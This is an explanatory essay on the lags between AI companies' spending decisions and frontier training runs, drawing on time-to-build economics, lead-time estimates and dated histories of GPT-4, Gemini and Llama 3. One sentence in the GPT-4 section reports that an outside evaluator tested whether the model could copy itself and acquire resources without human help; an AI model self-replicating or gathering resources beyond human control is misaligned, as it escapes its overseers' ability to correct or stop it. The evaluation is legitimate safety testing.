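# Lags between AI investment decisions and frontier training runs

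## The steps between a spending decision and a trained model

After an AI company decides to spend more on computing, it has to find the money, take delivery of chips, put them in a building with enough electricity and then train a better model, which itself takes months. These steps create a long lag between an investment decision and a frontier training run, the training of a model that is among the largest by compute, or the most capable, at its time. The lag complicates accounts of the AI industry after 30 November 2022, when the American company OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT. Rivals responded to the launch with a burst of competition and investment, but some of the models released in the following months resulted from decisions made before it.

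The best-known case is GPT-4, which finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, about three months before ChatGPT was released. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, which many accounts treat as the start of the race. ChatGPT was fine-tuned from a model in the GPT-3.5 series that had finished training in early 2022 (OpenAI, 2022). The rivalry that followed ChatGPT's release therefore cannot explain the size of either training run.

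### From the decision to a working cluster

Most of the money is capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on long-lived assets such as chips and data centers. According to *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, from the research institute Epoch AI, investors facing uncertain returns tend to raise spending in increments, perhaps tenfold at a time, and see what the resulting products earn before committing to the next increase. A shock like the release of ChatGPT therefore mainly affects the next spending decision. Projects already under way mostly keep their planned size, though a company in a hurry may enlarge them.

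The decision is also often split between companies. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power from cloud partners such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The laboratory plans the training run, but the capital spending appears in another company's accounts, so neither company's records show the whole decision.

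The next step is financing. For years the biggest technology firms could pay out of cash because their profits were large, but that has become harder. *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans* (2026) puts the AI capex that Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle planned for 2026 at roughly $700 billion. Google planned to spend $185 billion of that, more than its 2025 cash flow of $165 billion, which puts it under pressure to borrow.

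Then the company orders chips. Because chips differ in computing power, analysts count them in H100-equivalents (H100e), named after Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 has about 2.3 times the peak rate of an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. The unit is based on chips' specifications, and real performance can differ.

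The chips are installed in a data center, the building or group of buildings that holds, powers and cools them. Chips wired together so that they can work on one job form a cluster. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that GPT-4's cluster probably had 25,000 A100s, the Nvidia chip before the H100. At the scale of newer sites, where a company can build depends largely on the electricity supply. A developer can connect to the public grid, build a power plant on the site, or do both in turn. The plan for Stargate Abilene, a very large data center in Texas that OpenAI uses, was to generate power from gas on the site first and connect to the grid later.

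These steps overlap a good deal. Chips can be on order while builders pour concrete, and a developer can apply for permits before the funding is in place. Large sites also open in phases. At Abilene, Epoch AI dates the clearing of land for the first two buildings to the end of May 2024 and the full operation of the first building to about 26 September 2025. Training began there before the first building was fully operational. OpenAI reported in *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (July 2025) that the first racks of Nvidia chips had begun to arrive in June and that it was already running early training jobs while construction continued.

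Installation cannot start until both the chips and a powered space are ready, and it takes time of its own. Epoch AI put all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e, but only about 16 million of those would have been running if installation took one quarter. With the steps in order, the arithmetic of the whole sequence is:

*release date = decision date + financing + the longer of (chip delivery) and (building and power) + installation + pretraining + post-training and testing*

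Under the middle term, if chips take six months to arrive and the building takes eighteen, halving the wait for chips would not bring the model forward at all, but finishing the building three months early would bring it forward by three months. The formula is a simplification, since a site that opens in phases has a separate date for each building, and a run can start once the first is ready.

A company can also skip the middle of the sequence through reallocation, which means moving chips or staff it already has to frontier training instead of building anything new. In a 2025 analysis, Epoch AI expected reallocation to matter because training compute could keep growing fivefold a year for another one or two years if a laboratory gave training a larger share of its chips, even if its total stock grew more slowly. Renting spare cloud capacity is also faster than building, though it has mostly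 served runs below the present frontier. Reallocation makes a race effect harder to date because it lets a company react within months, while a new data center would take years.

### From pretraining to release

Pretraining is the first and usually the longest phase of training, in which the model learns to predict large amounts of data, mostly text. It requires the cluster, but much of the preparation can be done without it. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-4*, describes how the company's engineers spent two years rebuilding their training software and designing a supercomputer with Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. They trained GPT-3.5 as a test run of the new system. They also predicted GPT-4's final loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces, from models that had used up to 10,000 times less compute. All of this could be done before the large run started, and a company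 that has done it in advance can use a new cluster sooner.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Epoch AI's documentation for its model database estimates it in two ways for Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in July 2023. The first multiplies 1.72 million chip-hours on A100s by the chip's peak of 312 trillion operations per second and an assumed 40% utilization, which gives about 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP. The second counts six operations per parameter for each unit of training text, which gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP for 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion units of text. The estimates differ by about 9% for this model, about which Meta published unusually full details.

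Post-training turns the pretrained model into a usable product. For GPT-4 it included reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank the model's answers and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Post-training can't start until there is a pretrained model, but some testing can start before the final model is ready. OpenAI began some safety tests on earlier checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training.

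"Training" can mean pretraining alone or include the later work of aligning a model. OpenAI said that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and also that it spent six months aligning the model before launch, partly with lessons from ChatGPT. The August date must therefore mark the end of pretraining, and the later work continued past 30 November. GPT-4's scale was set before the race began, but OpenAI could still adjust the later work in response to it. The scale mattered more for this model, because OpenAI found that its capabilities came mainly from pretraining and that reinforcement learning from human feedback did not improve its exam results. The same does not hold for reasoning models, which developers train, largely by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. A company can raise their capability after pretraining has ended, so the end of pretraining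 is a weaker guide to when the decisive work took place.

Releasing a model is a choice as well as a technical step. The *System Card* says that OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before launch, partly because of what it called "acceleration risk", the danger that racing would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and speed up AI development. A company may hold back a finished model if it worries about racing, or release it sooner if it worries about losing.

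### Two dates for every model

Every model thus has at least two dates, the end of its pretraining and its public release, and the gap between them is the release lag. GPT-4 was released more than three months after ChatGPT, but its pretraining had ended three months before ChatGPT came out. A chart that uses release dates places GPT-4 after ChatGPT, which would mislead anyone asking whether competition following ChatGPT's release made the GPT-4 run larger.

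Most of the data use release dates. Epoch AI's database records the day of publication, announcement or release for nearly all of its 3,731 models, but it has no field for the day training ended. It lists the length of training where a developer reported it, which is for about 15% of models. The entry for Llama 2 70B gives 1,728 hours of training, or 72 days, and a publication date of 18 July 2023. A reader cannot tell from this whether the run ended in January or June. Epoch AI's "frontier model" label also depends on release dates, since it applies to models that were in the top five by training compute when they were released. A model can therefore miss the label if its developer delays the release while rivals publish models trained with more compute.

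Release dates can also make training appear to speed up when only the wait before release has shortened. Suppose a company finishes one run each year and releases each model seven months later. If competition makes it cut the wait to three months, the next release comes eight months after the previous one instead of twelve, even though the runs are still a year apart.

Measurement adds further delay and some error. Outsiders have to estimate training compute when companies don't disclose it, and rivalry has made disclosure rarer. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's hardware and training compute in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), citing both "the competitive landscape" and safety. By May 2026, Epoch AI described its data on closed frontier models after early 2025 as limited. Evidence is therefore most limited for the years when a race effect should be easiest to find.

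### What counts as a race effect

A race effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the competition that followed ChatGPT, which nobody can observe. *Inferring causal impact using Bayesian structural time-series models* (Brodersen, Gallusser and colleagues, 2015) defines the effect of any market event in the same way, as the observed series minus the series that would have occurred without the event. For a quantity that multiplies from year to year, a ratio is more convenient than a difference. In an invented example, training compute grows fivefold a year with the race and would have grown fourfold without it. After two years of the race, compute has grown 25-fold instead of 16-fold, a ratio of about 1.6. If the first year's runs were already fixed when the race began, compute has grown 20-fold instead of 16-fold, a ratio of only 1.25. The lag therefore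 delays the effect and makes it smaller at any given date. A small effect can then stay within the error of the estimates for some time longer, and this further delay is the detection lag.

Brodersen and colleagues at Google estimate what a quantity would have done without an event, using its earlier behavior and comparison series that moved with it before the event. The event must not have affected the comparison series. If an advertising campaign in the United States spills over into Canada, for example, using Canada as the comparison makes the campaign's effect look too small. AI has hardly any unaffected comparison series, because every large developer saw ChatGPT and they all buy from the same few chip designers.

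The remaining option is to extrapolate from older trends, but this grows less certain with each year after ChatGPT's release, and the older record is short. Epoch AI's chip-sales data begin in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the other designers, so they cover at most one year before the release.

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds a shift in the capex of Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft from 2023 and interprets it as the start of an "AI infrastructure race". Apple made no comparable jump, which counts against explanations that would have affected all large technology firms alike, such as general economic conditions. But neither the timing nor the contrast with Apple separates the effect of rivalry from that of customer demand. In Epoch AI's account of the boom, ChatGPT and its successors gained hundreds of millions of users and billions in revenue, and the investment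 followed; Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in 2023. A company with no competitors would also have bought chips to serve those customers. The race effect, as defined here, is only the spending beyond that, and no published data series separates the two.

### Why 30 November 2022

The launch of ChatGPT is a convenient starting point because it was public, has an exact date and drew reactions that people recorded at the time. Fortune's *Google's search dominance made it complacent until now* (2023) mentions the report that someone in Google's management declared a "code red" over the threat to its search business. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, later said the phrase was not his, but did not deny that someone had used it.

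ChatGPT's release is only a conventional starting date, because heavy investment came before it. Epoch AI traces the massive scaling of compute back to 2020, and OpenAI's two years of work with Azure must have begun around early 2021. Training runs would very probably have kept growing without ChatGPT, so its effect should be measured against a trend that was already rising steeply.

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), a rule restricting exports of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. *BIS issues interim final rule to implement additional export controls* (2022), a summary by the law firm Thompson Hine, explains that the rule was meant to limit China's ability to buy or make high-end chips with military uses. The Bureau named AI among the applications that concerned it.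 According to the Bureau, the rule took effect in stages on 7, 12 and 21 October, the last of them 40 days before ChatGPT's launch. A comparison of the months before and after the launch therefore reflects the effects of both the export controls and ChatGPT, most obviously for Chinese developers.

Competitive pressure also increased in stages. OpenAI expected GPT-4 to add to it, and forecasters the company recruited predicted that delaying the release another six months, or publicizing it more quietly, would reduce acceleration. Google had a new shock in March 2023, when its employees learned that Samsung might replace it with Microsoft's Bing as the default search engine on its phones, according to a New York Times report that Fortune discussed the next month. A company that changed its plans only then did so three to four months after ChatGPT's release, and any resulting training run would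 come that much later.

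## What lead-time models predict about the date of a race effect

The delay before a race effect begins depends mainly on the lead time, which is the time between committing to something (chips, a building, a power plant) and being able to use it. Economists have studied lead times for factories and other buildings since at least the 1920s, under the name "time to build". Their measurements give a rough idea of how long large projects take, and a short formula converts a lead time into the expected start date of a race effect.

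### Time to build

*Indicators and Stages of Investment in Plant and Equipment* (Zarnowitz, 1973) describes a model that the economist Michał Kalecki presented in 1933. In it, machines arrive a fixed "gestation period" after firms order them, and manufacturers work on all outstanding orders at once. A jump in orders therefore raises production gradually, and the extra machines start to arrive only after the full period.

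Kydland and Prescott (1982) brought the idea into modern macroeconomics in *Time to Build and Aggregate Fluctuations*. They assumed that new productive capital takes more than one period to build, and called this a crucial feature of their model. They fitted the model to quarterly data for the postwar American economy, and it reproduced fluctuations in output surprisingly well for such a simple model.

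If a factory takes four quarters to build and the firm pays for it in equal parts over that time, a decision to build in January raises spending at once but adds no capacity until the following January. For the same reason, AI companies' capital expenditure should respond to a shock well before their training runs do.

Real firms don't all take the same time, so economists often estimate a distributed lag, which is the share of the eventual response that comes after one quarter, after two quarters and so on. In 1965, Shirley Almon estimated one from the 1953 to 1961 records of large American manufacturers, comparing their capital appropriations (money formally set aside for investment) with what they later spent. According to Zarnowitz, her best fit showed firms spending 15% of the money within half a year, 45% within a year, 77% within six quarters and 92% within two years. Spending peaked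 around the end of the first year and was fairly symmetrical around that peak.

Zarnowitz estimated average lags of three to five quarters from orders and building contracts, which roughly agrees with Almon's results. He also warned that small differences in the estimated coefficients can produce very different lag patterns, so the average is much easier to establish than the shape. This makes a race effect hard to date, because its first appearance depends on the fastest projects, and therefore on the shape of the lag.

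Almon's lags also end with the payments, when a factory may not yet be operating. *The Facts About Time-to-Build* (Koeva Brooks, 2000) timed whole projects, using newspaper and trade-journal articles about a sample of listed companies. New plants took around two years in most industries, in both booms and recessions. Only 9% of the firms delayed or abandoned a project, which is a reason to treat most of the construction under way in November 2022 as fixed.

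She measured from the date a firm announced a plant, and much of the planning can come before that. Millar, Oliner and Sichel (2012), in *Time-to-Plan Lags for Commercial Construction Projects*, measured the planning stage for more than 80,000 American offices, hotels, shops and warehouses between 1999 and 2010. It averaged about 17 months from the hiring of architects to the start of construction. Weighted by cost, the average was more than 28 months, because large projects take longer to plan. They cite an earlier study by Montgomery, which found that construction of nonresidential buildings took another 17 months on average. The two 17-month averages add up to 34 months, so an ordinary commercial building whose planning began in December 2022 would open around October 2025. Data centers differ from these buildings, and AI companies have more reason to hurry than most developers. Still,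 measuring only from groundbreaking could miss half of the delay.

### Lead times for AI computing

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho made comparable estimates for AI in Epoch AI's September 2025 analysis of lead times, which also describes how investors raise spending in steps. They listed what limits a laboratory at each level of investment in computing and how long it takes to remove that limit.

| What the laboratory needs | Investment in computing | Lead time |
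|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | about 0 years |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 years |
| A new data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| A major upgrade of a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| A new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Renting is quick because cloud companies let customers reserve hundreds or a few thousand chips at short notice. A thousand H100s running for two months at 30% of their peak rate perform about 10²⁴ operations, roughly the scale of the training run for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. For larger runs, laboratories tend to buy chips, and tens of thousands of chips take tens of weeks to arrive. Meta needed six months to add 10,000 A100s to one of its clusters.

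The estimate of about two years for upgrading a chip factory includes 12 to 18 months for the equipment, most of it from the Dutch company ASML, to arrive, plus time to install and tune it. For a new factory, Edelman and Ho started from the roughly three years that the chipmaker TSMC expected construction to take in Arizona and added time for permits and preparation.

Lead time rises from almost nothing at $30 million to four or five years at $300 billion, a range of four tenfold steps. This gives the rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year. The rule fits some of the older evidence better than the rest. Koeva Brooks found that a project's size generally made no difference to its lead time. *K Wasn't Built in a Day* (Fernandes and Rigato, 2025) used Indian records of factories, canals, airports and other large projects, and found that a project 1% larger takes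 0.18% longer, so one ten times larger takes about 1.5 times as long. At that rate, a tenfold increase in size would lengthen a two-year project to three years, as the rule implies, but a six-month project to only nine months, rather than the rule's eighteen.

The findings are compatible if the type of project matters more than its size. In Edelman and Ho's table, the long delays appear when a laboratory has to construct buildings instead of only buying chips, and then when it has to enlarge the chip supply itself. Two data centers of different sizes could take about the same time, especially if the larger one opens in phases. The date of a race effect would therefore depend more on the type of project a company chose in December 2022 than on the amount it decided to spend.

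Edelman and Ho mainly asked whether growth would slow. Their argument depends on investors waiting to see what one step earns before paying for the next. Majd and Pindyck, in *Time to Build, Option Value, and Investment Decisions*, analyze investments of this kind, where a firm pays in stages, can't build faster than a certain rate and earns nothing until the project is complete. The firm can change its plans as information arrives, so a calculation that treats the spending schedule as fixed is unreliable. When each step takes longer, investors learn later whether the last one paid off, so the next one comes later too.

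Epoch AI's forecast starts from OpenAI, which probably had more than $15 billion worth of computing at the time and was increasing it about 2.2-fold a year. At that pace it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, or around 2035 with longer lead times. Growing from $15 billion to a trillion takes a little under two tenfold increases, so counting one extra year for each increase only once would delay the cluster by less than two years. The forecast delay is longer because Edelman and Ho let the delays accumulate as computing grows.

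Edelman and Ho were confident about the direction of the effect but much less so about its size. Better benchmarks, or better knowledge of how economic returns grow with computing, might let investors judge an investment before it had earned anything. Lead times can also shrink. xAI built its Colossus data center in 122 days, when a project of that size typically takes up to two years. Edelman and Ho said there was little evidence on how much time extra money saves. They thought it plausible that a tenfold increase adds only four months instead of eight, though the eight-month figure does not quite match the "around a year" they give elsewhere.

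A forecast of this kind assumes that investors wait for one cluster to earn money before ordering the next, but a company that fears falling behind may order sooner. The race would then speed up growth by removing the waits between steps, even if every chip and building took as long as before. Chip sales and laboratory spending since September 2025 can be used to test whether investors waited.

### From a lead time to a date

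The simplest model of a race effect has growth continuing on its old path until the lead time has passed and then becoming faster:

*log C(t) = log C₀ + g·t + d·max(0, t − t₀ − L)*

*C(t)* is the training compute of the largest run that a developer could start at time *t*, counted in years from some starting date, and *C₀* is its value on that date. The logarithm turns growth by a constant factor into a straight line with slope *g*, the yearly growth that would have happened without the race. The companies change their plans at time *t₀*, and *L* is the lead time. The term *max(0, t − t₀ − L)* is zero until the lead time is over and then counts the years since. In each of those years the race adds *d* to the growth, so on a logarithmic chart the line bends upward at *t₀ + L*.

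As an illustration, suppose that training compute was growing fivefold a year and that decisions made in December 2022 eventually raised this to 7.5-fold. In base-10 logarithms *g* is 0.70 and *d* is 0.18, the difference between log 7.5 and log 5. Every year after the bend multiplies the race effect, measured as a ratio to the old trend, by 1.5. The results for two lead times are:

| Date | Ratio to the old trend if *L* is six months | Ratio to the old trend if *L* is two years |
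|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 1.22 | 1 |
| December 2024 | 1.84 | 1 |
| December 2025 | 2.76 | 1.5 |
| December 2026 | 4.13 | 2.25 |

The excess starts in mid-2023 with the shorter lead time, but with the longer one it has still not appeared by December 2024, two years after the decisions. Finding no acceleration in the record on that date would rule out an effect through fast routes, but not one through new data centers.

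Using a single value of *L* makes the bend too sharp. If the extra growth arrived as gradually as the spending in Almon's study, some of it would come early. Suppose each half-year's spending falls at the midpoint of that half-year, and the last 8% comes in the half-year after the second year. The ratio is then about 1.08 after one year and 1.45 after two. A single lead time of 1.1 years, close to Almon's average, gives no effect after one year and a ratio of 1.44 after two. Spreading out the lead times barely changes the ratio once the effect is large, but it means the effect has no clear start date.

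Training and release add to these lead times. Edelman and Ho define lead time as ending when a company deploys the model, but the figures in their table mostly cover the time needed to obtain chips, buildings and factories. Three months is a reasonable allowance for pretraining, since Llama 2 70B took 72 days. GPT-4's release lag was about seven months, though a hurried company might take less time. If pretraining takes three months and release takes another six, the bend appears nine months later in data that use release dates. That puts it in March 2024 for a six-month lead time and September 2025 for a two-year lead time.

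A race effect would be hard to detect even after it began to increase training compute. Suppose that estimates of a model's training compute are typically wrong by a factor of two to three. An excess that grows 1.5-fold a year would take 1.7 years to reach twofold and 2.7 years to reach threefold. Until then, a model made larger by the race would look much like an ordinary model whose compute had been overestimated.

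Using many models should help, because their errors partly cancel out. If *σ* is the typical error in the logarithm of one estimate and *x* is the number of years between the bend and a model's release, the standard error of *d* is

*σ / √(sum of x² over all models)*

With four evenly spaced frontier models a year, *d* exceeds twice its standard error after about two years if the typical error is twofold, and after about two and three-quarter years if it is threefold. This is no faster than waiting for one model to stand out, partly because twice the standard error is a stricter test. Doubling the number of models would shorten the wait by only about a fifth. Models from the first months after the bend add little because the two lines have barely separated.

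This calculation is generous because it treats the old trend as exactly known and the errors as independent. If analysts began to overestimate closed models after developers stopped disclosing details, the growing error could look like an acceleration.

### How the dates could be wrong

The formula needs a single decision date, which companies rarely have. Sachs and Hart (1967), in *Anticipations and Investment Behavior*, wrote that a decision on an investment project is "not an event but a process". They studied the largest American makers of durable goods, whose spending each quarter came from money appropriated two to six quarters earlier. Plans were fairly firm three quarters ahead, although later surprises still affected them somewhat. If AI companies planned in the same way, the release of ChatGPT could have changed their spending only slightly before about September 2023.

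Firms may also invest before demand arrives. Abel and Blanchard, in *Investment and Sales*, estimated that American manufacturers waited three quarters for deliveries and found it costly to adjust quickly, so they considered expected future sales when deciding how much capital they wanted. An AI company that expected chatbots to sell well could have ordered chips in early 2022. Those chips would have arrived around ChatGPT's release or soon after, and a model trained on them could look like a reaction to it. Under the definition of the race effect, the chips belong to the old trend because the company would have bought them anyway. Dated orders can sometimes distinguish such purchases from reactions to ChatGPT, which a chart of training compute can't do.

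After the launch, a company that expects fierce competition in 2025 may order chips and buildings in 2023, before its rivals have done anything. This spending is part of the race effect, and the lead time still applies because the chips have to be delivered and the buildings finished. But a company's spending may come before the rival moves it was meant to answer.

The most doubtful assumption is that lead times are fixed. Fernandes and Rigato tested it using a banking shock in India. From 2015 the central bank's audits forced commercial banks to set aside more money against bad loans, and firms that depended on the most affected banks could borrow less. A firm with one standard deviation more exposure to the shock started 7.5% fewer projects, but its chance of completing an ongoing project in any given period rose by 6%. Fernandes and Rigato argue that firms short of credit become impatient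 for income and pay to finish what they have begun. Projects that appeared close to completion sped up the most, while those that had just started slowed down.

The finding shows that firms can choose how fast to build, although a credit squeeze is very different from a technology race and a 6% change would barely move the dates. Much larger changes are possible at higher cost. During the Second World War, builders worked around the clock to finish the Pentagon ahead of its original schedule, and it cost $63 million instead of the $35 million first budgeted. If rivalry made AI companies similarly impatient, the first effect would be at sites already near completion in late 2022. Finishing those sites sooner could have brought a larger run forward within months, without anyone planning a new building.

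A race may thus both lower *L* and raise *d*, and a single measurement isn't enough to separate the two effects. If the ratio to the old trend is 2.25 in December 2025, the lead time may have been one year with a growth bonus of 1.5-fold a year, or two years with a bonus of 2.25-fold a year. A year earlier, the ratio would be 1.5 in the first case, while the second would show no increase over the old trend. Delivery and construction records can also help distinguish the cases, because they can be used to measure *L* without training compute data.

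Spending more doesn't always shorten lags when every rival is also spending more. Zarnowitz found some signs that lags lengthen when equipment makers are busy. In his estimates, the lag for equipment doubled as the ratio of unfilled orders to shipments rose from 3 to 6, although the evidence for this was weak. Koeva Brooks found no such effect of the business cycle on lags for new plants. Chips are equipment, and most come from a few suppliers, so Zarnowitz's result may be the better guide to chip deliveries. If so, one company could shorten its wait by moving to the front of the queue, but the others would wait longer. The largest training run would then happen sooner without the industry's total computing growing any faster.

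Finally, a company may build early what it would have built anyway. In Fernandes and Rigato's model, firms rush to complete projects before a temporary tax credit ends, which shifts investment from later years into earlier ones. Competition could do the same. Suppose a company planned a run for December 2025, in line with fivefold yearly growth, but carried it out in June 2025 instead. The run would be 2.24 times the trend for its date, which is almost exactly the excess that the two-year example gives for December 2026, after two years of faster growth. If the company still carries out its next run in December 2026 at the planned size, the excess will be gone by then.

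One large run is therefore poor evidence of a lasting change in growth. A run brought forward is still a race effect while it lasts, and it may matter a great deal to people worried about how soon a capability arrives. If the whole schedule moves forward by six months, the 2.24-fold excess is permanent, but yearly growth returns to its old rate.

### Predicted dates for four routes

A company can react by reallocating chips, putting new chips into existing buildings, constructing new campuses or relying on new chip factories. The table counts from December 2022 and uses Edelman and Ho's lead times for the last three. For reallocation, it allows up to three months, a guess based on how quickly companies can rent or reassign chips. Pretraining and the release lag add nine months in every row. For every route except reallocation, the last column adds 1.7 to 2.7 years, as in the example of growth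 rising from fivefold to 7.5-fold.

Reallocation has a different detection lag because a company can't keep shifting chips to frontier training indefinitely. If it raises the share of its chips used for frontier training from 20% to 40%, its largest run can double once, and then growth continues at its previous rate. Distinguishing a doubling from error takes about four models if the typical error is twofold and about ten if it is threefold. At four models a year, that is one to two and a half years.

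| Route | Lead time | A larger run could start | First release | The change stands out from error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reallocation | 0 to 3 months | December 2022 to March 2023 | September to December 2023 | September 2024 to mid-2026 |
| New chips in existing buildings | about 6 months | June 2023 | March 2024 | late 2025 to late 2026 |
| New campuses | 1 to 3 years | December 2023 to December 2025 | September 2024 to September 2026 | mid-2026 to mid-2029 |
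| New chip factories | 4 to 5 years | December 2026 to December 2027 | September 2027 to September 2028 | mid-2029 to mid-2031 |

The starting dates depend on measured or estimated lead times, and the last column also depends on the invented growth rates. A stronger race would stand out sooner. If growth doubled from fivefold to tenfold a year, the excess would reach a factor of two after one year and a factor of three after about 1.6 years.

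The campus row is the least certain, because its lead times may leave out some of the planning that Millar and colleagues measured and because sites vary widely. Edelman and Ho mention that Meta expects its Hyperion cluster to take four to five years from the start. A company that had already secured land and power before ChatGPT could beat the row's earliest date.

The table is most useful for ruling out explanations. A model released in the spring of 2023 came too early for any of the four routes, unless its developer trained and released it in much less than nine months. A jump among models released in early 2024 could come from reallocation or newly bought chips, but could hardly come from a campus that a company decided to build after ChatGPT. Upgrades to existing chip factories take about two years, so they could have increased chip supply from around December 2024. Factories that companies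 decided to build in response to ChatGPT would only start production at the end of 2026, so they can't explain the size of any model released so far.

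## The dated histories of GPT-4, Gemini, Llama 3 and Grok 3

The histories of GPT-4, Google's Gemini, Meta's Llama 3 and xAI's Grok 3 are a useful check on the general lead times behind these predicted dates, because they are well documented and the developers got their chips in different ways. OpenAI trained on a supercomputer that Microsoft had built for it. Google used a type of chip that it had designed and had been running for years. Meta used chips that, according to its chief executive, it had ordered with video recommendation in mind. Elon Musk's company xAI bought 100,000 chips and installed them in an empty factory.

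For each model, the total lag below runs from the earliest hardware step with a known date to the public release. Companies rarely announce a decision on the day they make it, so the true lag is usually somewhat longer.

### GPT-4

Microsoft traces GPT-4's hardware to around 2018, when OpenAI asked whether it could supply computing on a very large scale. The companies became partners in 2019 and began building supercomputers in Azure for OpenAI's models. GPT-4's cluster does not seem to have come from a single order. Microsoft's engineers added chips in steps, extended the network and tested how much the cooling and backup power could support. Nidhi Chappell, who headed the product team, said that the clusters were larger than anything the chip and network equipment suppliers had ever tested. The engineers therefore spent some of the lag learning to keep tens of thousands of chips working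 on one job for weeks, and faster deliveries would not have removed that part of it.

OpenAI's two years of work on its new software and supercomputer began around March 2021. Fortune (2023) reported that GPT-4 was released on 14 March 2023, so the total lag was about 24 months. The training run ended in August 2022, about 17 months after the work began.

OpenAI has not said when GPT-4's training run began. The personal website LifeArchitect gives May 2022 as the start date without citing a source. That date would mean pretraining took two to four months. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*, most of the training text ends in September 2021, but this is weak evidence of when the run began, since a developer can train on text it collected long before.

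OpenAI kept changing GPT-4 after it "finished training". That same August, the company began recruiting outside experts to test the model, and it eventually worked with more than 50. They tested a series of versions, and OpenAI used data from their findings to train later ones. The Alignment Research Center, one of the testers, examined whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. The center never had access to the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at some kinds of problems, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. OpenAI was still testing the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before the release.

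OpenAI had therefore done most of the computation by August 2022. It found that the later work did not improve exam results, but it tested this only on multiple-choice questions. The pretrained model averaged 73.7% and the post-trained model 74.0%, although scores on individual exams moved by up to 13 points. OpenAI left out written answers because it thought its way of collecting them favored the post-trained model, so the comparison may understate what the later work added.

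ChatGPT did affect that later work. OpenAI says it improved GPT-4's behavior using human feedback, including submissions from ChatGPT users. It could hardly have had those submissions before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, when about half of GPT-4's release lag, 104 days, remained. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content and 40% more likely to give factual answers. It does not say how much of either improvement came from ChatGPT users' feedback.

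Nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether ChatGPT also moved the release date. Its success may have made OpenAI hurry, but using the new feedback also took time. Microsoft later confirmed that the new version of its search engine Bing, which had opened to testers in February, already ran on GPT-4, so some of the public was using the model about five weeks before its official release. Bing competes directly with Google's search engine, so the February date is perhaps the one the race is most likely to have changed, though neither company has said that it did.

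### Gemini

Google had plenty of chips when ChatGPT appeared, but it had split its AI researchers between two laboratories. Researchers at Google Brain, the in-house team, had developed the transformer, the design OpenAI used for the GPT models. DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, had stayed largely independent. The Next Web noted that DeepMind had made remarkable advances in biology and reinforcement learning, with less obvious commercial results.

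Google Brain and DeepMind had started working together before they merged. The Information reported in March 2023 that they were collaborating on a secret project called Gemini, according to The Decoder's *With Google Deepmind, Pichai is going all in*. Google combined them on 20 April, 141 days after ChatGPT's launch, so dating Google's response from the merger puts its start some weeks too late. Google DeepMind's (2023) announcement said the changes would "accelerate our progress in AI". Alba and Love (2023), in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*, described the merger as the latest of Google's moves to avoid falling behind.

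On 10 May 2023, Sundar Pichai told Google's developer conference that Gemini was still in training. Google announced Gemini 1.0 on 6 December and put the middle-sized version, Pro, into its chatbot Bard the same day. It released the largest version, Ultra, to the public on 8 February 2024.

Google's technical report on Gemini describes training Gemini Ultra on TPUv4s, chips of Google's own design, in several data centers at once. Google had used TPUv4s since 2020, so it did not have to wait for a new kind of chip. Linking data centers also let it run a job too large for one site without constructing a new building. But Google has not said how many of the TPUv4s it installed after November 2022, so some may have been new.

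With that reservation, Gemini is a test of how fast reallocation works. Google had a training run under way no more than 161 days after ChatGPT's launch. Pro came out 210 days after Pichai's remark, and Ultra 274 days after it. Even for a company that already had suitable chips, the reaction took a year or more, and most of that time was spent training the model and preparing it for release. The estimate in the previous section was that the first models from reallocation would come out between September and December 2023. Pro came out near the end of that range, and Ultra more than a month after it.

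The test also assumes that Gemini was a reaction to ChatGPT. Google had already trained large language models, including PaLM, which OpenAI compared GPT-4 against, and it would very probably have trained a successor anyway. The race more plausibly changed how many people and chips went into one project. If Brain and DeepMind had each planned a run of the same size, pooling their chips would have produced a one-time doubling in the size of the largest run.

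### Llama 3

Meta was already increasing its spending on AI when ChatGPT came out. In October 2021 it planned capital expenditure of $29 billion to $34 billion for 2022, and named AI for ranking and recommendations as a large factor in the increase, according to the transcript on MarketBeat. In October 2022, five weeks before ChatGPT's release, it expected to spend $34 billion to $39 billion in 2023, compared with $32 billion to $33 billion in 2022. In Meta's *Third Quarter 2022 Results Conference Call* (2022), Dave Wehner, the finance chief, attributed substantially all of that growth to AI capacity. He said Meta was building new data centers for the next generation of AI hardware and expected benefits for the Facebook feed, advertising and Reels, its short-video feature. Neither he nor Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, mentioned language models in their prepared remarks.

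Zuckerberg later explained the purchases on Meta's February 2024 earnings call (Meta, 2024). He said that the company had at first built too few clusters for Reels, and that he then decided to build enough for Reels and another AI service of the same size, which he expected to emerge.

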